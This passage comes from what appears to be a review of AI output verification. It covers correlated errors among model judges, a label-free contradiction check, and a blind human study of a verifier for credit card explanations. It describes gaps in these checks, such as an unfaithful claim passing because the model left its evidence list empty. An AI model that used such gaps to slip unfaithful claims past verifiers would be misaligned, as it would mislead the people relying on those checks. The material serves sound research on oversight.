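If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this overlap rises to 8.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers the overlap only to 7.2%, because much of it comes from the models' individual error rates. In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

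Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no labels. An auditor gives two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both sentences, they must have made a shared error. The check can't detect cases where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, so a good result doesn't prove that a panel is reliable.

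Shared errors matter most when the judge resembles the verifier. Suppose the verifier is right in half of the disputes, and a judge supports it in 80% of the disputes where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. The verifier is then right in 80% of the disputes where the judge supports it. If the judge has similar weaknesses and supports the verifier in 60% of the disputes where the verifier is wrong, that figure falls to 57%. Adding more judges with the same weaknesses would barely help. Better models may not solve this either, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

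A panel is still useful for choosing which cases people should examine. In Kohli's experiment, the majority verdict was right on 63% of the items where the judges disagreed and 91% of those where they were unanimous. A split vote is therefore a good reason to ask a person to check the case, though a unanimous vote is a weaker reason to skip that check.

### When people and the verifier answer different questions

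Even blind human judgments can't settle a dispute if the people and the verifier applied different standards. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a verifier that checks language models' explanations of credit card recommendations. For each claim, the model lists the names, numbers and evidence it relied on, and the verifier compares this list with the supplied data. Three raters judged 25 claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Their majority verdict matched the verifier's on only 12 of the 24 claims compared, with a kappa of 0.02.

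Gupta reads this as support for automatic verification, because the raters also disagreed with each other, while the program always gives the same verdict on the same input. But a program can also be consistently wrong. All three raters accepted four claims that the program had rejected, mainly because of number formatting. For example, the model had listed 6000.0 where the data had 6000.00, and the program required an exact match. All three raters also rejected a fifth claim that the program had accepted. The text mentioned "general purchases", which did not appear in the data, but the model had left its list empty, so the program had nothing to reject.

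The raters had judged the text, and the program the list. Someone who wants to know whether the text is faithful to the data should side with the raters on these five claims, though the program followed its own rules correctly. Gupta attributes most of the gap to these claims, but they make up only five of the twelve disagreements, and the other seven could have different causes.

A second blind study looked at 25 claims that the program had rejected for citing the wrong type of evidence. A majority of the raters agreed with the program on 22 claims (88%), but kappa was 0.00 because the sample contained only rejections, and kappa can't exceed zero when one side gives the same verdict every time. One rater disagreed with the program more often than the others because they consistently accepted the final totals as adequate evidence for a comparison between cards. More raters could not settle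 this dispute without a decision on how strict the rule should be.
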